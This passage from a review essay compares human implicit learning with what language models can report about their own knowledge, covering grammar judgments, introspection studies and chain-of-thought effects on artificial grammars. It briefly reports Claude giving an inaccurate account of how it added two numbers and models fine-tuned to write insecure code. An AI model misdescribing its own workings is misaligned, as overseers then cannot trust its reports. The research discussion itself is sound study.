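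This result counts only slightly against the idea that mere exposure produces mainly unconscious knowledge. The scores were so low that there was little knowledge of any kind to detect. The lowest level of confidence was also "probably", which isn't the same as a guess. And the students reported the basis of their answers only once, at the end.

Other researchers have tried to measure learning without asking for judgments. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (Jenkins, Leung and colleagues, 2024) reports three such experiments. In the first, 28 adults heard three nonsense words in a row and clicked on each one on a screen as quickly as possible. The first word determined the third, as in Gómez's experiments on variability, and the middle word came from a set of 24. Anyone who had learned the link should have been quicker to find the third word, and slower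 when the researchers broke the pattern. The other two experiments used the names of familiar objects and abstract shapes. Jenkins and colleagues found little evidence of learning in any of the three experiments, although two earlier studies with similar tasks had found some.

They concluded that these tasks did not measure implicit learning effectively. That may be true, but people may instead have learned very little, and reaction times alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A measure that avoids conscious judgment still has to be sensitive enough to detect the learning. Shanks and St. John set the same sensitivity requirement for tests of awareness.

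## What language models can say about what they have learned

People in grammar experiments can use knowledge they can't state. Language models sometimes do the same, but they also state rules correctly and then break them. They can name some rules that were never stated in their training.

Researchers can examine the probabilities a language model computes as well as its answers. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) defines a model's explicit knowledge as what it can answer, and its implicit knowledge as everything that anyone could compute from its probabilities. This sense of "implicit" is much wider than the psychologists'. For instance, if a model can tell which chess moves are legal, its implicit knowledge includes perfect play, because a long enough calculation would find it. Even in simple cases, a model may be unable to report its implicit knowledge.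 Any model's probabilities determine its penalty on the sentence "what is your name", but according to Hongler and Emil, no current model could estimate that penalty if asked.

### Probabilities and questions

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two ways of finding out what a model knows about English. Its grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

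| Method | What the model receives | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Each sentence on its own | The probabilities of the two sentences |
| Single question | One sentence, and a question about whether it is good English | The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |
| Comparison | Both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and a question about which is better | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |

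Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest of which were early versions of GPT-3.5. Using the models' probabilities nearly always produced at least as many right answers as asking them questions, and the models did better when a question showed them both sentences. Hu and Levy also asked the models to predict the next word of a sentence and to choose the more plausible of two words. In general, the less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

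Other researchers had drawn broad conclusions about models from their answers to questions alone. Dentella and colleagues, for example, had asked GPT-3 to judge sentences and concluded that it lacked understanding even of common words. Hu and Levy object that such a question tests both whether the model has learned the pattern and whether it can report the result of applying it. Shanks and St. John had similarly objected to tests of awareness that are harder than the task itself.

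The gap also differs somewhat from the one found in people. Arthur Reber's participants could tell that a string was well-formed but couldn't say why, so they had judgment knowledge but couldn't report their structural knowledge. A model that gives "Every child has studied" the higher probability but picks the other sentence when asked can't report even the judgment. A person with the same gap would use the correct sentence in speech but pick the wrong one on a multiple-choice test.

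Larger models have mostly closed this gap in accuracy. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights on 1,048 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the good sentence:

preference = log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence)

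If the good sentence is ten times as probable as the bad one, the preference is 2.3. The researchers measured the preference in the model's answers the same way, from the probabilities of "1" and "2". Some models give "1" a higher probability whatever the question, so the researchers asked each question twice, once with the sentences in each order, and averaged the two preferences for the good sentence.

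Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers tested them using the models' probabilities, but larger models did better when the researchers asked them questions. Hu and Levy had suggested that a model's probabilities might represent what it knows, and its answers only how well it performs. That is hard to maintain for models whose answers are more accurate than their probabilities.

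Although both methods were accurate, they agreed surprisingly little. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose each method gets 90% of the pairs right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A kappa of 0.25 raises that only to 86.5%. The model's answers and its probabilities must therefore depend on partly different knowledge. This matters in practice because proofreading a letter relies on the model's judgments, while writing one relies more directly on its probabilities.

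### Whether a model has special access to itself

A model may answer a question about grammar correctly without using the probabilities it assigns to words. Most English speakers can't state the rule that adjectives of size come before adjectives of colour, but a model may repeat it from a grammar book in its training text. A correct statement of the rule is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge in a model than in a person who has never read about it.

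Song and colleagues tested whether a model can introspect by checking whether its answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Some of the models they compared had the same design and training but different random starting weights. The researchers focused on 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed at least slightly.

A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But they matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, and their correlation with its own was weak, at most 0.25. The result was the same when the models were asked only which of two words better continued a text. It held even for nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, where there is no correct answer to push all the models towards the same choice.

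In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a question. The models predicted their own responses better than other models did, even when the others had trained on the same facts about those responses. But they often failed when the response was long, and they were no better than other models at predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. Training on self-prediction also did not clearly improve their performance on a broader test of self-knowledge.

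The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Binder and colleagues gave the models practice at predicting themselves, but Song and colleagues did not. Binder and colleagues also compared models that were less alike, so a model might have predicted itself best only because the comparison included no nearly identical model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might succeed at their test, but they could not include them because most companies don't reveal the probabilities the test requires.

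### Adding one way and explaining another

A model may also explain its own answer incorrectly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One part of the network estimates the answer while another works out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

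Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned the two skills from different evidence. It learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for adding. If so, its explanation accurately describes how people add.

Dienes and colleagues tested their volunteers' stated rules by applying them to the test strings. That check would not expose this mistake, because carrying the 1 also gives 95, so the researchers had to look inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a second network that imitates parts of the model, using 30 million units that often respond to recognizable concepts. They traced which units influenced which, then suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

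The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. So the case shows that such false explanations occur, but not how often. The same model's explanations can also be accurate. The researchers found the intermediate steps inside the network when the model wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, but they found no sign of a calculation when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number.

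### Words that won't come out

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it but would recognize it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in language models. They gave six open models from 2024 the definitions of 1,503 English words and 903 Chinese words, and asked for the words. They counted a word as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts. Depending on the model, the failure rate was 15 to 29% for the English words and 57 to 72% for the Chinese ones.

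The models could recognize most of the missing words among four options. For example, when asked for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* 21 times. But it picked the right answer, *unilateralism*, from the list whatever the order of the options.

A model could pass this test by working out which option best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another word that roughly fitted, models chose that word in 28 to 41% of cases. Xia and colleagues therefore tested whether a hint would help the models produce the word themselves. They gave the first letter of each English word and the first character of each Chinese one, and let the models try 20 more times. The table shows how many of the missing words the models then produced.

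| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Given the letter *u*, Qwen2.5-72B produced *unilateralism* in all 20 attempts. The hint may help the model retrieve a particular word, or it may let the model search the words that begin with *u* for one that fits. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, the model already had the word, which it had failed to produce 21 times. If it found the word by searching, though, it may never have linked the word firmly to its meaning.

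This is a failure of recall, like those Calderon and colleagues found with reversed facts. It isn't implicit knowledge in Reber's sense, because the models couldn't produce the word without help. Letting them reason in writing also helped, by 31 percentage points in English and 6 in Chinese.

People with a word on the tip of their tongue usually know that they would recognize it. The models could reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. They gave the tip-of-the-tongue reply about equally often for words they could recognize and words they couldn't. How often they gave it depended mostly on who had made the model. In a wider test on the English words, Mistral-7B gave this reply 1,468 times and Gemma-3-27B gave it four times.

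Each model's internal activity partly predicted whether it would find the word. But the failures of the other five models predicted this better, so the activity may largely reflect how hard the word is for any model. Song and colleagues had likewise found nothing specific to one model when they compared near-twins.

Xia and colleagues did not test people on the same words, so their study can't show how different people are. The Chinese results are also less secure, because under the strictest way of counting, models missed more Chinese words than they recognized.

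### Definitions that a model can't apply

Psychologists usually find people who can use a rule but can't state it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for models that can state a rule but can't use it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly recognized that they didn't.

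They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem. A few questions are then enough to detect it. In more formal terms, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of questions is a keystone if, for any interpretation a person might have,

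f = f* on the keystone questions ⟹ f = f* everywhere

The inference can fail if a model misunderstands the concept in a way that no person would. The researchers call this a potemkin, after the fake villages with nothing behind their facades.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. If a model got the definition right, it then had to do three things:

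1. Classify examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme.
2. Generate an example that meets certain conditions.
3. Edit an example so that it fits the concept or no longer fits it.

The models failed at 40% of both the generating and the editing tasks. In classifying, they got about 28% wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The published rate for classifying is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would give 1.

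In a further test, each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether its own answer was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The rate was about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use of a concept. DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat better at classifying examples than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that doesn't reason before answering, and worse at editing them.

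The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the claim that no human would show it is doubtful. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorize definitions without being able to apply them. It also criticizes the doubled scores and the lack of a human comparison group. Stanley's experiment, described in the first section, had already shown that people can be told a rule and still apply it inconsistently.

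Some tasks also required more than knowing the concept. A model might have to illustrate two psychological biases while avoiding a third, or include a particular word in a literary example, and it could fail because of the concept or the added requirement. For psychology, the models also had to find biases in Reddit posts, where the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists had chosen. A person who knew the definitions might still disagree with the majority. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the 28 or 40% is peculiar to models.

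Anthropic's explanation of the addition case may apply here too. Definitions of a haiku appear across the internet in nearly the same words, so a model gets a lot of practice at stating them. Writing a new haiku requires counting syllables, but a model doesn't receive text in syllables. People usually have the opposite experience with language, because they speak it for years before anyone teaches them a rule.

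*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that explaining a procedure and carrying it out depend on separate pathways in a model, and that this separation makes reliable execution impossible. That seems too strong, because reasoning before answering nearly eliminated the contradictions in Mancoridis and colleagues' test. In Loo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 also nearly always followed the simple rules it stated, though it had just written them down and could consult them.

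Newer models still make some mistakes of this kind. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with invented laws. Models that failed had typically identified correctly how a quantity decayed in the invented world, but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Knowledge from training apparently overrode what they had just worked out from the prompt.

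*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a case with a simpler cause. The task was to write sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome, such as 5, 8, 6, 9, 6, 8, 5. Claude Opus 4.7 described the pattern correctly, counted its words and revised its drafts, but two of the three pairs that should have matched in length still differed by one word. Llama 405B got a perfect score by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order. Claude evidently understood the task but chose a harder way to do it, so a wrong result after a correct explanation doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the task.

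### Rules that no training example stated

A model can repeat the definition of a haiku because many people have written it down. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can state something they could only have worked out from examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about places with invented names. One statement, for example, was that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but several identify the city as Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't succeed by naming a nearby one.

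The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model had none of the distances in its prompt and could not write out its reasoning, but it often gave the right answers. Other models learned how biased a coin was from the results of single flips. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its definition. For example, after seeing many pairs such as f(19) = 6, a model might answer that f divides a number by 3 and rounds down.

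A model might also give a correct definition by luck, since some functions are common answers. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on 19 functions with different names. They then compared how often the model gave each definition when asked about the function it described and when asked about the others. Models gave a definition more often when asked about the function it described, though they never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted.

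Putting up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt worked worse than fine-tuning, and failed almost completely for the cities and the coins. The opposite happened with the reversal curse, probably because the bias of a coin, like a grammar, can only be learned by combining many examples, here more than a hundred flips. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used far more examples in fine-tuning and chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do.

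Betley and colleagues found something similar for behaviour in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to Song and colleagues, models that Betley's team fine-tuned to write insecure code could then report that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as dangerous, so the models could have learned to give the description without observing their own behaviour.

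Knowledge is explicit if the learner can report it, whether it is in a model's weights or its prompt. These experiments show that knowledge in the weights can be either implicit or explicit. One model could report the identity of City 50337, which was only in its weights and which no training example stated. Claude's method of addition was also in its weights, but Claude described a different method. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether a model can report what it has learned.

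The results also qualify the previous section's suggestion that a model may be unable to report what it has learned because its weights are not part of its input. The model can answer "Paris" without inspecting its weights if fine-tuning on the distances changes them in a way that also changes its answer to a question about the city's name.

This could happen if training gives "City 50337" nearly the same internal code as Paris, since that would improve all the predictions at once. Everything the model had already learned about Paris, including its name and its food, would then apply to the new city. Dienes, Altmann and Gao's network handled new symbols in much the same way, by fitting them to roles it had already learned. Treutlein and colleagues' results don't establish that training had this effect. If it did, models should be best at reporting structures that already have a name, such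 as a city or a common function. They should be much worse at describing an arbitrary set of states and arrows like the small grammar, even after learning to sort its strings.

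## Artificial grammars given to language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning

Several researchers have given language models tasks much like Reber's, usually with the training strings in the prompt. A model can judge a new string immediately or write out its reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. Chain of thought often helps with mathematics, but it has lowered one model's score on artificial grammars by more than 20 percentage points. Some psychologists have found that people also do worse on this task when they put things into words, so the two effects may have a common cause.

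### Three human experiments on two models

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, took three experiments previously done on people and repeated them with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o answers straight away, while o3-mini is a reasoning model, trained to reason before answering.

In the first experiment, Schuler and colleagues taught adults and children nine invented nouns and their plurals, such as *mawg* and *mawgka*. In one version, five nouns took the regular ending *-ka* and four were exceptions. In the other, only three were regular. The regular nouns were the most common, so *-ka* appeared on 37 of the 49 plurals in the first version and 29 in the second. The learners then gave plurals for six new nouns. The table shows how often they used *-ka*.

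| | Five regular nouns | Three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Training plurals with *-ka* | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

On average, adults and o3-mini used *-ka* about as often as they had encountered it. Children nearly always used it when most nouns were regular and seldom used it when most were exceptions. GPT-4o's use of *-ka* also depended heavily on how many nouns were regular, but it used the ending less than half the time even when most were. When Ma and Xu asked about the pattern afterwards, o3-mini identified *-ka* as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs and GPT-4o in none.

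The second experiment, by Valian and Coulson, used sentences such as *alt deech erd hift*. *Alt* and *erd* are markers, and each can come only before words from its own set. After 24 sentences, learners judged 96 more, half of them ill-formed. Some of these had the words in the wrong order (*deech alt erd hift*), and others had the wrong pairings (*alt hift erd deech*). Learners almost never missed a wrong order. They had trouble with the pairings but improved during the test when the markers were very common.

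Neither model improved during the test, and the frequency of the markers did not affect their performance. O3-mini rejected nearly everything, so it must have scored about 50%. In many runs it wrote that it had found no general rule and had accepted only sentences that matched an example. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the well-formed sentences and none of the ill-formed ones, so it was about 80% correct, slightly better than people.

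GPT-4o never accepted a wrong pairing, yet it could not report which words went with which marker. This could be judgment knowledge without reportable structural knowledge. But the model also rejected 40% of the correct sentences, so it may just have been rejecting unfamiliar combinations.

For the third experiment, Ma and Xu used the two finite-state grammars of Alamia and colleagues. They made each ill-formed string by changing one letter, for example XXVJ to XXTJ, and told the model whether each answer was right. Both models improved over the trials, and both did better on the easier grammar, as people had. The models saw 120 strings, compared with 480 for people, but all the earlier strings and corrections remained available in the models' prompt.

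Ma and Xu ran each model only 15 times on each version of the first and third experiments (three sets or orderings of the material, repeated five times each) and five times on each version of the second. They set GPT-4o to choose its most likely answer every time, so the repeats probably added little, and its 15 runs may be closer to three participants than to 15. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference between o3-mini's 75.6% and 56.7% is weak evidence that the number of regular nouns didn't affect its answers. The two models also differ in more than reasoning, so the experiments can't show what reasoning contributed.

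Networks can learn an artificial language very well without writing any reasoning. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares 102 adults with small GPT-like networks trained from scratch on one such language. A network trained on sentences labeled right or wrong reached 100% on grammaticality judgments. People also got feedback after every answer, and their best score was 79%, on the seventh day.

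### Why putting it into words can hurt people

Arthur Reber reported in 1976 that people did worse on an artificial grammar when he told them to look for rules. Fallshore and Schooler found in 1993 that people did worse when asked to put what they had learned into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, cite both results but note that not every study has found such an effect. Dienes and Scott, for instance, found that telling people to search for rules made no reliable difference to their overall scores.

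One explanation is that a description leaves out much of what a person knows. In an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber from eight faces that all fit a similar description. Of those who first spent five minutes describing his face, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of those who did something else. Describing the face may draw attention away from the visual memory needed to tell the faces apart.

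Putting things into words also encourages people to look for simple, general rules. Someone who notices that most strings in the small grammar begin with M may decide that they all do and reject VXVS, even if every pair of letters in it is familiar. Williams and colleagues found that people who had to explain why items belonged to a category learned more slowly when the category had exceptions. This tendency to look for simple rules seems a plausible account of the grammar results too, although it doesn't explain why the effect is so inconsistent.

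### One hundred grammars

Liu and colleagues tested whether chain of thought has a similar effect on models. They generated 100 finite-state grammars, each with six states and letters drawn from the whole alphabet. For each grammar, they showed the model 15 well-formed strings and asked whether another string followed the same rules. They asked 44 such questions per grammar, 4,400 in all, and half were about ill-formed strings. In one condition they told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and in the other they told it to reason first.

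| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Seven of the eight models did significantly worse with step-by-step reasoning than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant drop, but it scored lower both with and without reasoning than Claude 3 Opus did when answering directly.

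The researchers also gave 440 of the questions to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o got 94.0% on the same questions without reasoning. This 36-point gap is between two different models because o1-preview could not answer without reasoning. But GPT-4o also fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned about a subset of the same size, so the change of model probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

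The drop in GPT-4o's score with step-by-step reasoning was about as large when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random. The score also dropped with simpler grammars of five states (from 88.6% to 76.6%) and four states (from 83.7% to 66.5%), but not with three, where GPT-4o got everything right in both conditions. When the model used a more elaborate method, writing five lines of reasoning and then voting for the best, it scored 64.6%, hardly better than with ordinary reasoning.

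### What the direct answers could be based on

GPT-4o's high scores without step-by-step reasoning don't show that it had worked out the grammars. Liu and colleagues made each ill-formed string by changing one letter of a well-formed one, which often produces a pair of letters that never occurred in training, so the model could have rejected many of these strings just by detecting the new pair.

They published one of GPT-4o's mistakes in full. The table sorts the 15 training strings by length.

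| Length | Training strings |
|---|---|
| Five letters | DGBDC, DGQQR, DZZGR, FDXDC |
| Six letters | DGQQUC, DGUMQR, FDMQQR, FDMUMR, FDQXDC |
| Seven letters | DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, DZGBDMR, FDMQUQC, FDMUXDC, FDQMUMR |

The test string DGBDQC follows the same rules as the training strings, and all five of its pairs (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occur in them. Changing the B to an M would create the pairs GM and MD, which occur in none of the training strings. A learner could therefore judge both versions correctly by accepting only strings made of familiar pairs, much as Perruchet and Pacteau's students did. Induction heads could supply information about pairs without any written reasoning. The researchers did not balance the test strings for chunk strength, so a correct answer could reflect knowledge of either the pairs or the grammar.

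When GPT-4o reasoned, it wrote that all the training strings were seven letters long, though only six of them were. It then checked the letters of DGBDQC one by one, found nothing wrong with them, and rejected the string because it had six letters.

### Lost statistics or bad reasoning

The drop might have occurred because writing out reasoning displaced a statistical judgment that words can't capture, as it may in people. Or these models might have reasoned badly, in which case a better reasoner would show no drop. The mistake about length fits the second explanation, since a correct written list of pairs would have led to the right answer.

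When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for pairs of letters, its score with step-by-step reasoning rose only from 64.4% to 68.4%. Either pairs explain less of its score when answering directly than the example suggests, or GPT-4o could not check them reliably in writing. The second explanation seems quite possible, because GPT-4o miscounted the letters in most of its examples.

Better instructions helped much more on another of their tasks, adapted from Williams and colleagues' experiment on exceptions. The model had to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belonged to. A general rule, such as one about cold and warm climates, gave the right class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, and the correct answers from earlier rounds stayed in the prompt, so the model could look them up. Without reasoning, GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average to get all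 ten right. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and it often still had only eight right after the maximum of 15 rounds. The researchers then told it to focus on the plate and check whether it had seen the same one before. With this instruction, it got all ten right by the second round in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. Reasoning had led the model to pursue the wrong rule, but the model could still use the correct answers in the prompt.

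The best evidence that reasoning can also interfere with a model's statistical judgment comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*. They gave 16 models nine sets of tasks that involve inferring a pattern from examples in the prompt, such as translating into an invented language or transforming a grid of symbols. Direct answers were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than answers after reasoning. To find out why, the researchers separated the content of the reasoning from its length:

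1. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, so even irrelevant text between the examples and the answer does harm.
2. They moved the model's own reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially, but it was still lower than with no reasoning at all.
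3. They compared filler with real reasoning. On two of the sets of tasks, models did better after filler, even when it was longer than the reasoning.

The reasoning therefore did harm through its content as well as its length. Zheng and colleagues found that models were worse at inferring a rule from examples than at applying a rule they were given. On one set of tasks, models both found the right rule and applied the true one correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet they got 16.7% of the answers right after reasoning. In many cases they evidently wrote down a wrong rule but gave the right answer, presumably because the examples still influenced them directly.

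Reasoning models narrowed the gap but did not clearly reverse it. On three of the task sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while direct answers averaged 26.5% from DeepSeek-V3 and 28.4% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, did much worse.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported a larger disadvantage for reasoning models. They showed eight models records of games with hidden rules, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25%. But every model had to state the rule, so the experiment doesn't compare stated knowledge with intuitive judgment. The comparison is also uneven because the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had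 only 32 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

Jin and colleagues describe what might go wrong with a simple equation. In slightly simplified form, each step of reasoning changes the model's error like this:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γ × noise

Here γ is how much the step changes the model's belief, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the right question. Ignoring noise, with γ = 0.5, a well-chosen step with α = 0.8 reduces the error to 60% of its previous value, while a misleading step with α = −0.2 increases it to 110%. The equation is an assumption about reasoning rather than a measurement, but it shows how the same number of steps can help one model and hurt another. Jin and colleagues report that guiding how a model chooses steps, solves each one and writes the final summary improved accuracy without retraining.

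A small test in Bánréti and Hunyadi's *Challenging AI* suggests that a reasoning model can miss even a simple regularity. They gave OpenAI's o3 thirty well-formed strings from an artificial language and asked it to work out the rules. Five of the language's ten words could only come first. O3 then accepted every correct string and rejected every string with an obvious error, but it misjudged every string in which one of those five words appeared later. It could have judged these strings correctly by noting which words came first in the examples. People also did poorly on these strings, judging about 40% correctly, though they had studied 165 examples and could also hear them. Bánréti and Hunyadi did not test the model without reasoning.

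These experiments make bad reasoning the more likely main cause of the drop in Liu and colleagues' test. A model that reasons well might still score somewhat lower, because filler text lowered scores even though it contains no bad reasoning.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the grammar test on reasoning models from 2026. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current ones are far better at reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy, if any, a current model would lose by reasoning step by step.

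A clean rerun would also be difficult. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Many models also reason even when asked for only the answer. The researchers therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For the first, they asked for the answer alone. For the second, they wrote the beginning of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode switched off, chain of thought improved accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over the first kind and 16.0 points over the second. Answers of the first kind ran past 16 tokens in 79% of cases, often because they contained reasoning.

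This criticism doesn't apply to most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, because they limited direct answers to ten tokens. But if someone reran the experiments without such a limit, a model might reason in both conditions, and that alone could eliminate the difference between them.

Scoring is another source of error. The first draft of *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reported that reasoning greatly lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests. But the scoring program had taken the first standalone capital A, B, C or D as the model's answer, so it would have counted the word "A" at the start of a sentence of reasoning as a choice of option A. After the researchers corrected this, the result no longer supported their prediction that direct answers would do at least as well as reasoning on one of the tests.

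The nearest recent evidence comes from *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on letters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 89.9% right with reasoning switched off and 81.9% with it on. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma4-31B. Each comparison uses a single model, so it isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview. But the rules in these tasks are easy to state, so Qwen's drop can't come from losing knowledge that is hard to put into words. Reasoning also doesn't generally reduce accuracy on easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found limited evidence that it significantly harmed Qwen3 models' accuracy on simple questions, though it made them slower.

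### Stereotypes and other associations

If reasoning weakened a model's use of statistics in general, it should also weaken associations that the model picked up from its training text. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with stereotypes. A model received a list of words about careers and families, and had to put a man's or a woman's name next to each. The score was:

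bias = share of career words given the man's name + share of family words given the woman's name − 1

If a model gives the man's name to six of seven career words and the woman's name to five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 1 means every choice follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Apsel and Jones tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, 50 times in each condition.

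| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias of the OpenAI and Claude models but had no significant effect on the other two. The Claude result is more informative than the OpenAI result because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

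Apsel and Jones then repeated the experiment with associations that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly use it for bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" more often goes with good things, such as peace and health. The models associated words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. So reasoning didn't weaken statistical associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings in values that developers have trained into the models, which concern stereotypes but not the word "cause".

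This suggests that reasoning doesn't always displace statistical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about grammars, because the associations were already in the models' weights, whereas the information about each grammar was only in the prompt. Text between the examples and the answer might interfere with knowledge from the prompt but not with knowledge in the weights.

### Habits picked up during a conversation

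Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, tested whether 17 models change their behaviour after a short experience, without a reminder. The benchmark has 300 items of three kinds:

1. Procedures: the model learns an unusual rule, such as a Ω b = 2a + b², and has to apply it after 10 to 15 distracting turns of conversation.
2. Conditioning: something goes wrong several times after a particular cue, such as a keyword or a type of file. When the cue returns, the model's first action should take this into account.
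3. Priming: the model reads a passage on a theme, such as an Arctic expedition, and later does a creative task. Another model scores how far the theme has influenced the result.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score, 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B with 64.1% and GPT-5 with 63.0%, while GPT-4o scored 50.3%. Models that can reason before answering thus did well, which would be surprising if reasoning generally harmed implicit learning. But the models also differ in age, size and training, and Qin and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

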